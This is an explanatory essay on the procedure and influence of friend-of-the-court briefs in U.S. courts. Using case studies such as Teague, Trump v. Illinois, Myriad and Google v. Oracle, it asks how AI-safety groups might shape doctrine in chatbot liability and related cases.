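# Can friend-of-the-court briefs shape judicial doctrine on AI risk?

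## What a friend-of-the-court brief is and how it reaches a judge

An amicus brief (from the Latin *amicus curiae*, friend of the court) is a written argument that someone outside a lawsuit files to tell the judges something about the law, the facts or the likely effects of a ruling. The filer is called an amicus (plural amici). Kearney and Merrill, in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, date the first recorded amicus in the U.S. Supreme Court to 1821, the year the court first took written briefs. Despite the name, amici are advocates who usually urge the judges to rule for one side, as Collins (2004) points out in *Friends of the Court*.

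AI risk here means the chance that the design, sale or use of an AI system causes serious harm, whether to one teenager talking to a chatbot or to very many people through misuse or loss of human control. Judges seldom encounter it under that name. It comes up in product liability suits, where a family argues that a chatbot's design injured or killed a user, and in free-speech cases, where a company argues that the First Amendment covers what its model produces. It also comes up when a developer challenges a law that would make it publish details of its training data, when a government agency and its supplier disagree about what the agency may do with a model, and when a court must decide whether a lab founded as a charity may become an ordinary company. The parties to these disputes want damages, a contract or relief from a law. Neither side necessarily has a reason to tell the judge how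 the ruling would affect AI safety in general, so outside groups hope to explain that.

### Who files, and what a brief is not

Almost anyone may try to file a friend-of-the-court brief. Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*, a page on a docket-statistics site, lists 6,700 filers other than the federal government in cases docketed in the Supreme Court's 2017 to 2025 terms, and three quarters of them appear only once. The most active filers include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that led 320 briefs, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which led 263. None of the 25 most active filers is a group founded to reduce harm from AI.

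The cover of the brief names the party the amicus supports, or shows whether it wants the court to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. An amicus may also support neither party, which suits a group that cares how the court words a rule but has no stake in who wins.

An amicus brief is not evidence. Evidence comes in through witnesses and documents, and the other side can challenge it by cross-examining a witness or objecting that a document is forged. An expert witness testifies under oath, and a federal judge must first check that the expert's methods are reliable. Nobody swears to the contents of an amicus brief or cross-examines its author. Whether this matters depends on the kind of fact. Case facts, such as what a chatbot wrote to a particular user, have to come from the evidence. The rules are looser for general facts, such as how language models tend to behave in long conversations,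 and judges do take these from briefs.

Filing a brief also does not make an outsider a party. To become one, it must intervene, which means persuading the court to let it join the case. An intervenor can usually present evidence and appeal, and the judgment binds it, whereas an amicus's involvement normally ends once it files its brief, as Collins notes. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026), which writes draft procedure for the federal appeals courts, is working on a rule whose current text describes amicus participation as the "preferred method for a nonparty to be heard" on appeal. Under that rule, a private intervenor would need a legal interest of its own, and concern about the precedent the case might set would not count. Most safety-focused organisations would be acting on that concern, so they would nearly always end up as amici.

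### The stages of a lawsuit

A federal civil case starts in a district court, in front of one judge. The defendant often opens with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claims would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If the case survives, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial. A party can also seek a preliminary injunction, an order that stops some conduct while the lawsuit continues.

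The loser can appeal. Three judges then normally review the district judge's work on the existing record, without hearing witnesses. After that, a party can ask the Supreme Court to grant certiorari, which means agreeing to hear the case. The Court takes about sixty cases a term.

Most of what is known about amicus briefs concerns those sixty cases, which also have the loosest filing rules. The Supreme Court Clerk's *Memorandum to Those Intending to File an Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023) distinguishes briefs filed while the justices are deciding whether to take a case (Rule 37.2) from briefs filed in a case they will hear argued (Rule 37.3). Private filers once needed the parties' consent or the Court's permission at either stage. Collins reported that the Court almost always gave permission, and the Supreme Court (2022) abolished the requirement from 1 January 2023. A filer now has to engage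 a lawyer admitted to the Court's bar, follow the format and meet the deadline, which in an argued case is seven days after the supported party files its brief. According to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37*, the amicus must disclose in the first footnote whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it, and who else contributed money, apart from the amicus's own members and lawyers.

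McKee writes in *Which Supreme Court cases are actually important?* that amici ordinarily have at least six weeks, but had 12 days in *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 case the Court heard on an expedited schedule. A small organisation without a draft already written will struggle to meet a deadline that short.

Appellate Rule 29 governs these briefs in the federal courts of appeals. The federal government and the states may file without permission. Everyone else, according to the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*, needs either the consent of all parties or leave from the court, and the court can strike a brief that would disqualify a judge. A filer seeking leave must attach the finished brief to a motion explaining its interest and why its points bear on the case. Once the losing side asks for a rehearing, a private amicus needs leave even if all parties consent. Judges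 do sometimes refuse briefs. Kearney and Merrill quote a 1997 order in which Richard Posner, then chief judge of the Chicago-based appeals court, rejected one on the ground that most amici merely repeat the litigants' arguments.

No national rule governs amicus briefs in district courts. A few of these courts, including the one in Washington, DC, have written local rules. In the others, the filer attaches the brief to a motion asking the judge to accept it. The judge can refuse the brief, or accept it and then ignore it. At the April 2026 meeting of the federal rules committee he advises, law professor Edward Hartnett described amicus participation in district courts as rare. This matters for AI disputes because they start in district court and some end there.

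The stage of the case also limits what a brief can do. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the complaint's facts as given, so a brief full of research on chatbot harms is of little use, while a good argument about what the word "product" means might help. A brief can do more on a motion for a preliminary injunction, because the judge weighs the public interest and may want to know what happens to people outside the case. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether the parties' own evidence leaves a real dispute, and an amicus cannot supply evidence that a party forgot to collect.

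### The Rule 29 amendments that did not arrive

The existing text of Rule 29 still applies. A stricter version could have taken effect on 1 December 2026, but the order that the Supreme Court (2026) sent to Congress on 8 April changes only Form 4, a questionnaire about a litigant's finances.

An early draft of the amendments would have required every private amicus to ask the court's permission to file, even if the parties consented. *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025), a post on a California appellate blog, quotes news reports that describe more than 400 comment letters, with plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers both opposed to the draft. The committee dropped the idea. In September 2025 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, sent the Supreme Court a milder package. One clause would have made an organisation name any member who had joined within the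 past year and given more than $100 towards the brief. The aim was to stop funders from avoiding disclosure by becoming members. The Conference's executive committee feared that people would stop contributing if doing so made their membership public, a concern the Supreme Court had recognised in *NAACP v. Alabama* in 1958. The rule-makers withdrew the package in March 2026, and in April the Advisory Committee voted five to one to cut the clause. One judge on the committee said it was unclear how large a problem the clause addressed.

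U.S. Courts' *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)*, a tracking page named for the two legislators who made the original suggestion, records that the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal procedural rules, approved the revised text in June 2026 for submission to the Judicial Conference. The text must still go through the Conference, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress, so it could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest. It would make these main changes.

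| | Rule 29 today | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | All parties consent, or the court gives leave | The same, with a new warning that the court disfavours briefs that add nothing to the parties' own |
| Ties to a party | Disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, or a party or its lawyer paid towards it | Also disclose whether a party has majority ownership or control of the amicus, and name the party; a party that knows of an omission must correct it |
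| Other money for the brief | Name every outside contributor, however small the sum | Name outside contributors of more than $100 |
| The amicus itself | Identity and interest in the case | Also history, experience, how its perspective will help, and its founding date if it is under 12 months old |
| Length | Half the limit for a party's main brief | 6,500 words |

Members of the amicus stay exempt from the funding disclosure, though the committee conceded in its explanatory note that a donor can exploit this by joining when they donate. General donations also stay private, so a brief on AI liability would have to name a foundation that paid for that particular brief, but not one that covered the group's rent and salaries. The founding date could matter more to AI groups than to most, because many of them are young and the committee warned in the note that judges may discount an amicus that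 appears to have been created for the lawsuit.

### How many briefs there are

Kearney and Merrill built a database of every case argued in the Supreme Court from the 1946 term to the 1995 term. Amicus filings rose by more than 800% over those fifty years, while the number of cases the Court decided hardly grew. The share of argued cases with an amicus brief rose from about one in ten in the early decades of the twentieth century to 85% by the end of the century.

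The number of briefs per case kept rising. Franze and Anderson (2018), in *Supreme Court Amicus Curiae Review*, counted 890 briefs in 63 argued cases for the 2017–18 term, then a record average of just over 14 per case. Supreme Court Report shows the same trend, though its numbers differ somewhat because it groups cases by the term in which they reached the docket. It has 15,481 briefs for the 2017 to 2025 terms. Cases docketed in the 2017 term drew an average of 11.6 briefs each after the Court agreed to hear them, and those docketed in the 2024 term drew 17.4. The average for the 2025 term is 19.8 so far, with 23 cases undecided. Close to half of all the briefs arrive earlier, while the justices are still choosing which cases to hear.

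A few cases with unusually many briefs raise these averages. McKee puts the typical case at 10 to 14 briefs, but *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson*, about penalties for sleeping outdoors, drew 110. Technology cases can also attract many briefs. *Gonzalez v. Google*, on whether a platform is liable for the videos it recommends, drew 80. If the justices take a major AI case, a safety organisation should expect to file alongside a similar number of others.

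### How a ruling becomes law for the next case

Doctrine is the body of rules that later courts draw from earlier opinions. The part of an opinion that was necessary to decide the case, called the holding, counts for more than the rest, called dicta, which later judges may follow or ignore. Suppose a court dismisses a family's claim against a chatbot company because they sued too late, and adds that a chatbot is a product. The holding is that the claim was too late, and the statement about products is dictum, though lawyers in the next case will certainly quote it.

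A court's holding binds the courts below it. A district court has no court below it, so its ruling binds only the parties; the Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that it does not bind even the same judge in a different case. A published decision of a court of appeals binds every district court in its region, or circuit, and in general later panels of the same appeals court, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. Judges in other circuits are free not to follow it. Appeals courts also issue many unpublished decisions, which settle the case but do not bind courts in later cases. A Supreme Court holding on federal law binds every court in the country.

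Product liability is mostly state law, and each state's supreme court has the final say on what that state's law means. A federal judge who decides whether a chatbot is a product under Florida law is therefore predicting what Florida's judges would hold. When the parties settle, as they often do, there is no appeal that could produce binding law.

A district court ruling can still be useful to someone trying to shape the law. When a question is new, other judges read the first ruling on it and may borrow its reasoning, though they don't have to.

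### Accepted, cited, influential

People who write about amicus briefs or raise money for them easily confuse three claims: that a court accepted a brief, that it cited the brief, and that the brief changed the result. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has accepted any amicus brief that follows its rules, so acceptance there means almost nothing. In a district court it means a little more, because a judge had to agree, but it shows only that the judge was willing to have the document on file.

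A citation at least suggests that someone in the judge's chambers opened the brief. Franze and Anderson (2020) found that the justices cited amicus briefs in 65% of cases in the 2019–20 term, a record at the time. But a judge can cite a brief to reject it or to support a conclusion already reached, and Kearney and Merrill found that cited briefs were no more likely than uncited ones to be on the winning side.

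A brief influences a case if, without it, the other side would have won or the same side would have won on different reasoning. Nobody can rerun the case to check, so researchers compare cases that drew briefs with cases that did not. This comparison has a selection effect, because filers choose where to file. According to Supreme Court Report, the Court took 13.8% of paid petitions supported by an amicus other than the federal government, and 2.1% of those without such support. The site warns that this difference is not an effect of the briefs, because amici file where the justices already look likely to take the case.

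## The view that briefs give courts law and facts they would otherwise miss

Samuel Alito, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, gave one of the best-known judicial defences of amicus briefs in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*, a 2002 tax case. He argued that a court can need outside help even when both sides have good lawyers, in response to Posner's complaint that most amici repeat the parties' arguments. Some amici know more about a subject than either party does. Others make an argument that a party avoids because it goes further than the client needs, or explain how a ruling would affect an industry that nobody in the courtroom represents. Because judges can simply ignore a bad brief, he reasoned, they have more to lose by turning away a good one.

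People who hold this view start from the limits on what a judge can know. A federal judge hears cases on subjects as different as drug dealing and software licences, with a few recent law graduates as research staff. The parties supply the facts and the law, and they leave things out for reasons unrelated to what the court needs. A lawyer may have overlooked an argument or conceded it at an earlier stage, or may fear that it will hurt the same client in the next case. A company sued over one chatbot conversation has no reason to volunteer how cheaply it could have changed the model's behaviour. The family suing it need not care whether their definition of "product" would also make sense for a model that anyone can download.

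Judges sometimes admit that they lack the technical knowledge a case involves. In a 2013 case about gene patents, Justice Antonin Scalia declined to join the majority opinion's passages on molecular biology because he could not affirm them "on my own knowledge or even my own belief". He accepted the two facts he needed after studying the lower courts' opinions and the expert briefs.

The justices also cite experts more than they used to. Feldman (2026), in *The Rise of Scholars' Amicus Briefs*, found that the justices cited 103 scholars' briefs in the 2015 to 2024 terms. Six of those citations came in *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Feldman isn't sure that such citations show persuasion, though. When Justice Alito cited historians in *Dobbs* for the claim that at least 26 of 37 states had banned abortion at every stage of pregnancy by 1868, he may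 already have made up his mind.

The view is right about a case only if an outsider told the justices something the parties had not, and there is some sign that the justices used it. Five Supreme Court cases come close enough to be worth checking.

### Legal arguments that neither side made

In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), Frank Teague, a Black man convicted of attempted murder by an all-white Illinois jury, argued that the Sixth Amendment entitled him to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. The prosecutor had used all ten of his peremptory challenges, which remove a juror without a stated reason, on Black jurors. Teague's ordinary appeals were over, so he brought the claim through habeas corpus, a separate procedure for people in custody. Neither he nor the state briefed the question that decided the case, whether a new fair cross-section rule could help someone whose conviction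 was already final.

The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, a California group that generally supports prosecutors, discussed that question in three pages of an amicus brief. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a plurality of four, held that new rules of criminal procedure do not apply to convictions that are already final, with two narrow exceptions. She did not rule on Teague's complaint about the jury. She acknowledged that the retroactivity of his cross-section claim had been "raised only in an amicus brief", but thought this acceptable because the parties had argued about retroactivity over another of his claims. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, was astonished that the plurality would adopt such a rule without oral argument on it and with only those three pages of briefing.

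A majority of the Court was applying the rule within months. In *More Than Slightly Retro*, Liebman (1991) counted six decisions that built the new doctrine, and in two thirds of them the parties had not briefed the issue that decided the case. He feared that the doctrine would sharply reduce the rate at which courts reversed in death-penalty cases, which was then 40 to 60%. The Court made the doctrine stricter in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) by abolishing the exception for what the Congressional Research Service's *Standards For Retroactive Application Based Upon Groundbreaking Supreme Court Decisions* describes as "watershed" rules of procedure. Kent Scheidegger, the foundation's legal director, called that change long overdue in the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision Teleforum*.

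*Teague* is good evidence that an amicus can put a question in front of the Court, because O'Connor wrote that the question came from an amicus brief. It is weaker evidence that the foundation changed anyone's mind about the answer. Justice John Marshall Harlan had proposed much the same rule in opinions of 1969 and 1971, and in 1987 the Court had adopted the half of his proposal that dealt with cases still on appeal. Some justices were probably waiting for a chance to adopt the other half. Without the brief, the Court might well have done so a year or two later in another case, and Teague's own case could have ended differently.

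The most recent and best-documented example began in October 2025, when President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, the state's part-time military reserve, into federal service to protect immigration officers around Chicago. He relied on a statute that allows this when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Illinois and Chicago sued. The parties argued mainly over how much disorder there had to be for the president to be "unable" and whether a court could question his judgment about it. Both sides assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers such as immigration agents.

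Lederman (2025), in *Brief of Professor Martin S. Lederman as Amicus Curiae*, told the justices that both sides were wrong and that "regular forces" meant the professional army. Lederman teaches law at Georgetown and used to work in the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on its powers. The first version of the law, passed in 1903, referred to the president's "other forces". Congress changed this to "regular forces" in 1908, when people commonly called professional soldiers "regulars" to distinguish them from state militias and temporary volunteers. American military law had used the phrase in that sense since 1776. If Lederman was right, the president had answered the wrong question, because he had considered only whether civilian officers could cope.

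Lederman filed his brief on 21 October. Eight days later, the Supreme Court ordered the parties to brief whether "regular forces" meant the military and what would follow if it did (*Order in Pending Case*, 2025). SCOTUSblog noted that the question echoed his argument. Illinois then adopted his reading, and on 23 December the Court refused, by six votes to three, to let the deployment go ahead. All six justices in the majority accepted that "regular forces" probably means the military. According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, Trump then announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

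Adam Liptak of the New York Times reported that the ruling was "in large part the result" of Lederman's brief, in a story that Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The argument behind yesterday's ruling* (2025) quotes at length. Lederman said on a podcast that he wrote the brief over a weekend, without much background in the statute.

But April Perry, the trial judge, had studied the statute's history and reached the same reading before Lederman did, as he said in his introduction. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the majority credited Perry with addressing the issue, and none of the opinions mentions Lederman. The justices already had her ruling, so a careful clerk could have found the point there, but it was easy to miss. Illinois had rejected her reading at trial and declined to defend it on appeal, the appeals court had avoided the question, and the government had dealt with it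 in a footnote. Given all this, and how soon the order followed the brief, the Court very probably would not have asked the question without Lederman.

He had much less control over how far the ruling went. He had urged the justices not to decide whether the president could lawfully use the army in Illinois, but five of them went further. They reasoned that the statute probably applies only where the military could legally execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act, a nineteenth-century law against using soldiers as police, usually forbids. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the sixth vote, stayed closer to the brief and would have said only that the president had not yet made the required finding about the military.

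Alito, who had defended amicus briefs in 2002, dissented. He criticized his colleagues without mentioning Lederman. He wrote that Illinois had given up the argument three times and that courts should decide the questions the parties choose to present. Justice Neil Gorsuch also wanted to rule only on the arguments the parties had preserved.

This principle is a serious obstacle in the lower courts, where the AI cases are. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), an appeals court had invited outside groups to argue a constitutional point the defendant had not raised, then ruled for her on it. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the ruling. The justices allow themselves more freedom than they allow other judges. An amicus who spots a missing argument in a chatbot case should therefore try to persuade a party to adopt it, preferably before the trial judge rules.

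### Corrections to the science

Two technical cases are often cited, but in both it is surprisingly hard to find that briefs gave the court law or facts it would otherwise have missed. This effect should be especially easy to find in technical cases, since judges need the most help there.

Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes whose mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. Nobody can patent a product of nature, and the challengers in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013) argued that a gene is still one after a laboratory removes it from the chromosome. Myriad replied that removing it breaks chemical bonds and so creates a new molecule. The appeals court had agreed with Myriad, assuming that such isolated fragments do not occur in nature.

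Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, told the Supreme Court that the assumption was false because chromosomes break apart in the body all the time and the fragments, including pieces of the BRCA genes, circulate in the blood. In *New Amicus Brief Filed on Behalf of Dr. Eric Lander*, his co-counsel Cohen (2013) predicted that the brief would play a key role. The brief supported neither party, but an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society described it as a strong critique of the reasoning behind the patents. Lander asked the justices to imagine what would have happened if someone had held patents this restrictive on HIV.

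The Court ruled unanimously that isolated genes are not patentable, but it allowed patents on cDNA, a synthetic copy of a gene without the stretches that do not code for protein. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, did not use Lander's correction, although Lander is often given credit for the ruling. Thomas accepted that isolating a gene creates a molecule that does not occur in nature, which Lander had denied. He held that this did not matter because he read Myriad's patents as concerning the genetic information and not depending on the chemistry of the molecule.

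The Justice Department had also proposed the line that Thomas drew. While the case was still in the lower courts, it filed an amicus brief arguing that isolated genes should not be patentable and that cDNA should be, as BioCentury's *Myriad Genetics, American Civil Liberties Union, Public Patent Foundation* reported. This position contradicted the long-standing practice of the government's own patent office. If an amicus influenced the result in *Myriad*, it was more likely the Justice Department than Lander. Lander may have made some justices more comfortable with the conclusion, and Scalia did say that he had studied the expert briefs, but there is little evidence that Lander had more influence than that.

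*Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned software interfaces, the names and formats that programmers use to call on code that someone else has written. When Google built its Android phone system, it copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming language. These lines were "declaring code", which names and organises the available tasks. Google wrote its own "implementing code", which carries out those tasks. Oracle, which owned Java, sued for copyright infringement.

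The Juelsgaard Intellectual Property and Innovation Clinic's *Brief Amici Curiae of 83 Computer Scientists in Support of Petitioner* (2020) explained that programmers had always reused one another's interfaces and that the industry depended on this. The Court ruled for Google, six to two. Justice Stephen Breyer explained the technology by describing a robot that fetches a recipe from a filing cabinet. He treated declaring code as further from the core of copyright than most programs, largely because it is closely tied to ideas that nobody can own. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had protected both declaring and implementing code.

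Breyer's account is close to the one the scientists had been giving courts for years, but he could have got it from almost anyone on Google's side. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Broad Support for Google in the First Round of Supreme Court Briefing*, Google argued that it had reused the declarations because nothing else would have worked, and 26 amicus briefs supported it. Breyer also had the record of a trial in which a jury had found for Google. He quoted the American Antitrust Institute's amicus brief on the danger of letting one company control an industry standard.

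Computer scientists were also divided. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Thin Tech Industry Support for Oracle* counted 32 briefs for Oracle and ten computer scientists among Oracle's supporters, including the security researcher Eugene Spafford. Judges who cannot assess the science themselves have to choose between experts, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to which experts are right.

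The scientists' explanation cannot by itself explain why Google eventually won, because it had stayed much the same since 2013, when they filed in the appeals court and Google lost. In 2014 they asked the Supreme Court to rule that nobody can copyright an interface. A signatory's post, *SCOTUS Amici curiae brief against API copyright* (2014), shows that the group included the creators of the programming languages Python and C++. The justices refused to take the case. After the jury's verdict and a second loss on appeal, 78 scientists asked again in 2019, and the Court agreed to hear it. But as the American Antitrust Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Prevents Copyright Owners from Controlling Functional Elements* points out, Breyer never decided whether interfaces can have copyright protection. He assumed that they can and ruled that Google's copying was fair use, a defence that depends on the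 circumstances of each case.

### Consequences for people outside the case

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a white applicant challenged the University of Michigan Law School's use of race in admissions. The university argued in its defence that students learn more in a diverse class. The Bush administration filed a brief supporting the applicant.

Twenty-nine retired officers and civilian defence leaders, including three former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the justices how the case could affect the military, which the parties had little reason to stress (Becton, Blair and colleagues, 2003, *Consolidated Brief of Lt. Gen. Julius W. Becton, Jr.*). They recalled that only 3% of Army officers were Black at the end of the Vietnam War, and that racial conflict in the ranks had damaged the military's ability to fight. By 2002 almost 40% of service members belonged to minorities.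 The group said the military could not recruit a diverse and highly qualified officer corps unless its academies and the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) considered race to some extent. ROTC trains students at ordinary universities, so a ruling against Michigan could reduce the supply of minority officers.

The government's brief had not mentioned that the military academies used race in admissions. Daniel Christman, a former head of West Point, told the Los Angeles Times that he had signed a friend-of-the-court brief because the administration's position would have forced the academies to change. At oral argument, the justices questioned the government's lawyer about the academies.

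O'Connor, writing for a five-justice majority, devoted a paragraph to the officers' argument. She repeated one of their sentences almost word for word and agreed that it was only a small step from the military to the country's other selective institutions. Observers on both sides noticed this. The National Association of Scholars' *Retired Officers Join Obama Administration in Fisher Case* (2012), which attacks the decision, says that part of her opinion relied partly on the officers. *Race as Mission Critical*, a law journal note, says she relied heavily on a separate argument, the need to prepare students for a diverse workforce, and supported it with the military example.

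The officers' brief clearly affected what the opinion says, but it is harder to tell whether it affected the result. O'Connor already had an argument for the university in *Bakke*, the 1978 case in which Justice Lewis Powell approved of diversity as a reason to consider race. The brief also covered a companion case, *Gratz v. Bollinger*, which the University of Michigan lost because its undergraduate admissions system gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. So the brief was not enough to win O'Connor's vote in both cases, though it may have helped persuade her that some use of race had to remain lawful.

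Kenneth Karst, a law professor quoted in The University Record, thought instead that she relied on the briefs to see what enlightened opinion in the country had come to accept. If so, she cared less about the officers' statistics than about who they were, and twenty-nine sociologists with the same statistics would probably have received less attention. This matters for AI because the people who know most about a model often work for the company that sells it. Former military leaders have since tried a similar approach in Anthropic's case.

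The reasoning lasted twenty years, until a more conservative Court ended race-conscious admissions at civilian universities in 2023, even though retired officers had again filed a brief. But Chief Justice John Roberts left the military academies out of the ruling, noting that they might have distinct interests.

### What the successful briefs had in common

The two cases with the best evidence of influence, *Teague* and *Trump v. Illinois*, were decided on legal arguments. The evidence is weakest for the two briefs in which scientists explained science. This should worry safety-focused organisations, whose main advantage is that they understand AI systems. Lander told the justices an important fact about DNA, but Thomas reached the same result without relying on it. A technical fact seems to help most when the legal test cannot work without it. The officers made this connection well by explaining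 both how military recruitment works and why it mattered to whether the government had a strong enough reason to consider race.

In product liability cases, courts in many states consider whether a safer design was feasible. An AI researcher could help a court understand the evidence on this by filing a brief that explains which safeguards are technically possible and what they cost. A general account of how language models can go wrong would not answer the feasibility question. The parties would still have to prove what the company being sued knew and did.

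The influential briefs also offered the justices positions that someone respected had already taken. Harlan had proposed the rule adopted in *Teague*, Powell had approved of diversity in *Bakke*, and Perry had read "regular forces" as the military. None of the filers asked the Court to invent a field of law. Filers who asked judges to recognise a new legal duty to prevent AI catastrophe would have no such support, but those who asked them to apply existing product law to software might.

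A filer's fame mattered less for legal arguments, because the justices could check the old statutes and opinions themselves. Lederman filed alone, and the foundation in *Teague* was an advocacy group with an obvious preference. On whether racial tension had nearly broken the Army in Vietnam, the justices had to decide whom to trust because they had no way to check. Judges cannot check most claims about advanced AI either, so the filer's independence and experience matter more for those claims.

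Finally, the justices had to be open to persuasion. Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests that opposing arguments matter little when the Court's middle justices already agree with the Trump administration, but that good ones count when those justices' preferences are weaker. That seems right for *Trump v. Illinois*, where the narrower question may have appealed to justices who did not want to rule on how far courts can review a president's judgment. Talking Points Memo's *One Amicus Brief May Have Given Supreme Court an Out* made this point soon after the order. AI may offer more such openings than abortion or guns do, since most judges have not yet made up their minds about it.

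### The objection that these are famous winners

One objection is that people remember these briefs because their side won. The justices received about sixty amicus briefs in *Google v. Oracle*, so whichever way they ruled, someone on the winning side would have made an argument like the opinion's and could have claimed credit for it.

The objection defeats any claim that rests only on resemblance, which includes most claims about *Myriad* and *Google*. It is much weaker against *Teague* and *Trump v. Illinois*, where the evidence does not depend on who won. In *Teague*, O'Connor recorded that only an amicus had raised the question. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court ordered further briefing eight days after Lederman filed, two months before it ruled. Even if the Court had ruled for Trump, the order would still suggest that an outsider had changed what the justices were considering.

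But the computer scientists lost in 2014, and the officers lost in *Gratz* and again in 2023. They were no less expert in those cases than in the ones they won. This counts against a strong version of the view, that judges go wrong mainly because nobody has told them the facts. It is consistent with a weaker version, that a brief can matter when the parties have left a gap and enough of the judges are willing to fill it.

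Five cases cannot show how often this happens. By Supreme Court Report's count, the justices receive roughly 1,700 briefs a term, so there could be a handful of successes since 1989 even if almost every brief made no difference. Estimating the rate takes statistics on many cases, but those statistics will miss influence that leaves no trace in an opinion. A researcher who counted citations in *Trump v. Illinois* would record no influence for Lederman. If the justices had adopted his reading without first asking the parties about it, Judge Perry would have got all the credit.

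## The view that briefs seldom change decisions and that few filers are heard

Philip Kurland, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, complained in the 1980s that most amicus briefs are "expressions of votes rather than reasons" (quoted in Lynch, 2004, *Best Friends?*). A sceptic like Kurland can accept that outsiders mattered in *Teague* and *Trump v. Illinois*, since with roughly 1,700 briefs reaching the justices every term, a few were bound to influence a decision.

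Sceptics disagree about why most briefs fail to change decisions. Some think judges decide according to their own values or settled law, then cite whichever brief supports the result. Others think briefs do move judges, but only when they come from the government or from a small circle of lawyers and organisations the Court already knows. A safety-focused organisation should spend its money elsewhere if the first group is right, but find a lawyer the Court knows if the second is.

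### Three theories of judging

Whether a brief can matter depends on what judges are trying to do. Kearney and Merrill describe three models of judging and work out what each implies for amici.

In the legal model, judges look for the answer that the text, its history and earlier decisions best support, and they consider the consequences of different rules. A brief helps if it contains something relevant that the parties left out. Briefs that repeat a party's argument don't help, however many there are, and may waste the judges' time. The Supreme Court officially takes this view, and has warned in its rules since 1990 that a brief which adds nothing is a burden.

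Political scientists mostly preferred the attitudinal model when Kearney and Merrill wrote. Under this model, justices arrive at the Court with fixed political beliefs, vote for the side those beliefs favour, and then use legal reasoning to justify the vote. Such a justice needs to know only the question and a few facts about the dispute, so even an excellent brief should make no difference. Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, two leading proponents of the model, wrote that they had virtually no evidence that interest groups independently affect the Court's decisions.

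Some political scientists add that a justice who wants a policy to last has to consider whether Congress will overturn the ruling and whether officials will carry it out. Such a justice would read the federal government's briefs closely, and the states' fairly closely, because those governments will respond to the ruling.

The interest-group model assumes instead that judges have no strong views on most questions and want organised groups to approve of them or of the Court. They can learn what they need from the covers of the briefs, which show who filed and on which side. Justice Scalia hinted at something like this in his dissent in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), where the Court ruled that psychotherapists need not reveal in federal court what patients tell them. Fourteen amicus briefs, most of them from professional associations, supported the privilege and none opposed it. Kearney and Merrill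 recount that Scalia found this unsurprising, since no "self-interested organization" exists to pursue the truth in federal courts. If the model is right, the side with many more briefs should usually win, whatever the briefs contain.

The attitudinal model does not easily explain why the Court was deciding nearly 40% of argued cases unanimously. But unanimity is weak evidence that briefs matter, because when nine justices with different politics agree, the law was probably clear enough without outside help. If the justices split along the usual political lines, most of them had probably chosen a side before they read any briefs. A sceptic can therefore combine the legal and attitudinal models and argue that briefs could change the outcome only in the remaining cases.

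AI may produce more cases than most subjects do in which justices can't easily tell which ruling would serve their values. Kearney and Merrill describe such a case as an exception to the attitudinal model. A justice who favours organised religion has to decide a tax dispute between the government and a fringe church, and it isn't obvious which ruling would help religion in general. A brief or two from mainstream churches could settle the matter. They expected such cases to be rare. In a suit over a chatbot's design, though, a conservative justice might see either an attack on business or a defence of parents, and a liberal justice might be torn between free speech and consumer protection. A brief could show such a justice which of those values the ruling would really affect. These cases will probably become rarer as the political parties take clearer positions on AI.

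### Posner's refusals

Richard Posner is the best-known judicial critic of amicus briefs. In his 1997 order in *Ryan v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, he complained about repetition and wrote that 16 years of mostly unhelpful briefs had persuaded him to examine requests to file "in a more careful, indeed a fish-eyed, fashion". He wrote on the subject again in 2000, after a colleague refused briefs from two anti-abortion groups and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation.

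Posner gave his fullest explanation in *Voices for Choices v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co* (2003), a dispute over what a telephone company, SBC, could charge competitors for using its network. A district judge had ruled that federal law overrode parts of an Illinois statute on these charges. SBC appealed with a 58-page brief. The leaders of both houses of the Illinois legislature asked to file briefs supporting SBC, as did a union representing more than half a million telecommunications workers.

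Posner refused all of their briefs, which covered the same ground as SBC's apart from a few extra citations and slightly more analysis on some points. He gave four general reasons for being strict. Judges already have too much to read. Parties solicit briefs to get around the limits on the length of their own. Everyone in the case has to pay lawyers to study and answer the extra briefs. Finally, many amici are trying to bring interest-group politics into court. He wrote that the amici had merely announced their vote when "they have no vote", and that a judge should not decide an appeal by asking who supports each side, as a legislator may quite properly do with a bill.

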